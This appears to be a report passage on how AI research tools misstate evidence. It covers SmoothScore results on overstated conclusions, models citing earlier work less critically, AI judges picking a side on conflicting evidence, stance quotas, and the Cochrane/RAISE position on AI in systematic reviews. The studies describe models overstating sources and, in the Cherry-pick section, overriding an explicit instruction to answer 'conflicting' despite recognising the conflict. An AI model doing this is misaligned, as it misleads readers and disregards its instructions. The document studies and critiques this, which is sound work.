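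SmoothScore assesses the main conclusions of a report. One AI agent searches the cited documents for support, and another looks for qualifications and contrary findings. An AI judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially stronger than the sources warrant. The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of questions. For every system on every question set, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, while 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions scored 3 or more.

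The judge may be somewhat too strict. In a check of 73 conclusions, a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had scored that high. SmoothScore also covers only the documents a report cites. An answer that cited trials A and B and described them perfectly would get the best possible score, so the measure can't replace a check for missing studies.

Smoothing decreased when the researchers gave the models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. On one set of questions, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. Reading the full text takes more computation, since the documents Sonnet 5 cited came to about 324,000 tokens (word fragments that models process) per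 report.

Criticism can also disappear when a model describes earlier research. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 conference papers on language processing and removed the sentences that contained citations. Six models then wrote replacements, using the neighbouring sentences and a few details about the paper. Of the original citations, 19% criticised earlier work or contrasted it with the citing paper's own, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' citations. Where the original citation was critical, the model's replacement was critical 35% to 51% of the time and supportive 13% to 31%.

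The models had to guess the missing sentences without seeing the originals, so they weren't rewriting criticism as praise. People might also fail to guess that a missing sentence was critical, but nobody tested this. The overall shortage of critical citations is better evidence because it doesn't depend on guessing each sentence correctly. If models write literature reviews the same way, readers may not learn that a study is disputed.

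Models can also pick a side when they are given evidence for both. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges the evidence on 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as conflicting, and instructed them to answer "conflicting" in such cases. A panel of three models still chose a side for 18.7% of the claims, and four other models, each working alone, did so for 21% to 48%.

Some of these choices are defensible. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. The panel answered that the evidence refutes the claim, and many doctors would probably accept that summary. Also, nobody had independently validated the "conflicting" labels. But when Xu asked two of the models separately whether the evidence was mixed, they recognised the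 conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had picked a side, so they could have mentioned it in many of their answers.

### Stance quotas and false balance

A developer could try to prevent one-sided answers by requiring a fixed number of sources for each side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested such a quota on 210 controversial questions with no accepted answer. They added true documents that favoured one side to the models' source collection, which pulled the answers towards that side. A filter then gave the models two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. On a scale from −1 to +1, this moved the average stance of the answers 0.11 to 0.35 closer to the middle.

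The middle is a reasonable target for questions of that kind, but the same quota can create false balance on a question such as whether a drug is safe. If 18 of 20 studies found that a drug was safe and two found that it was harmful, the answer would cite two on each side, and readers would think researchers were evenly divided. Citing studies in proportion would avoid that, but it is still vote counting, which ignores the size of the trials.

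A better rule would be to choose sources by size and quality and report how many of the eligible studies found each result. The answer should also name the strongest study against its conclusion and explain why that study doesn't change the conclusion. Readers would then see the opposing case without getting the impression that both sides have equally good evidence.

### The joint statement and RAISE

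Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for systematic reviews, published a joint position on AI in late 2025 (Flemyng et al., 2025). It allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. People must oversee the AI, and the reviewers remain responsible for the result.

Reviewers must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, including decisions about eligibility, risk of bias and certainty. They should name the tool, its version and the date of use, and explain which parts of the review it affected. They should justify their choice with evidence of the tool's performance, and disclose its limitations and any interest they have in it. They should plan this in the protocol. They generally don't have to declare AI that only corrects spelling or grammar.

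The four organisations also support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for everyone involved in producing reviews, including the developers of AI tools. They call on developers to publish how a tool works, full reports of how they tested it, and its known limitations and biases, which could include having trained or tested it only on papers in English. Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* describes this part of the statement as urging developers to comply. The organisations can enforce rules on authors who want to publish with them, but not on AI companies.

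The statement and RAISE apply to evidence syntheses such as systematic reviews, not to everyday answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about reminders gets no protocol, no accountable author and no editor to check which studies were excluded. Even if the chatbot's developer chose to follow RAISE, that person could learn from the published tests how often the system misses studies, but not which studies are missing from the answer they received.
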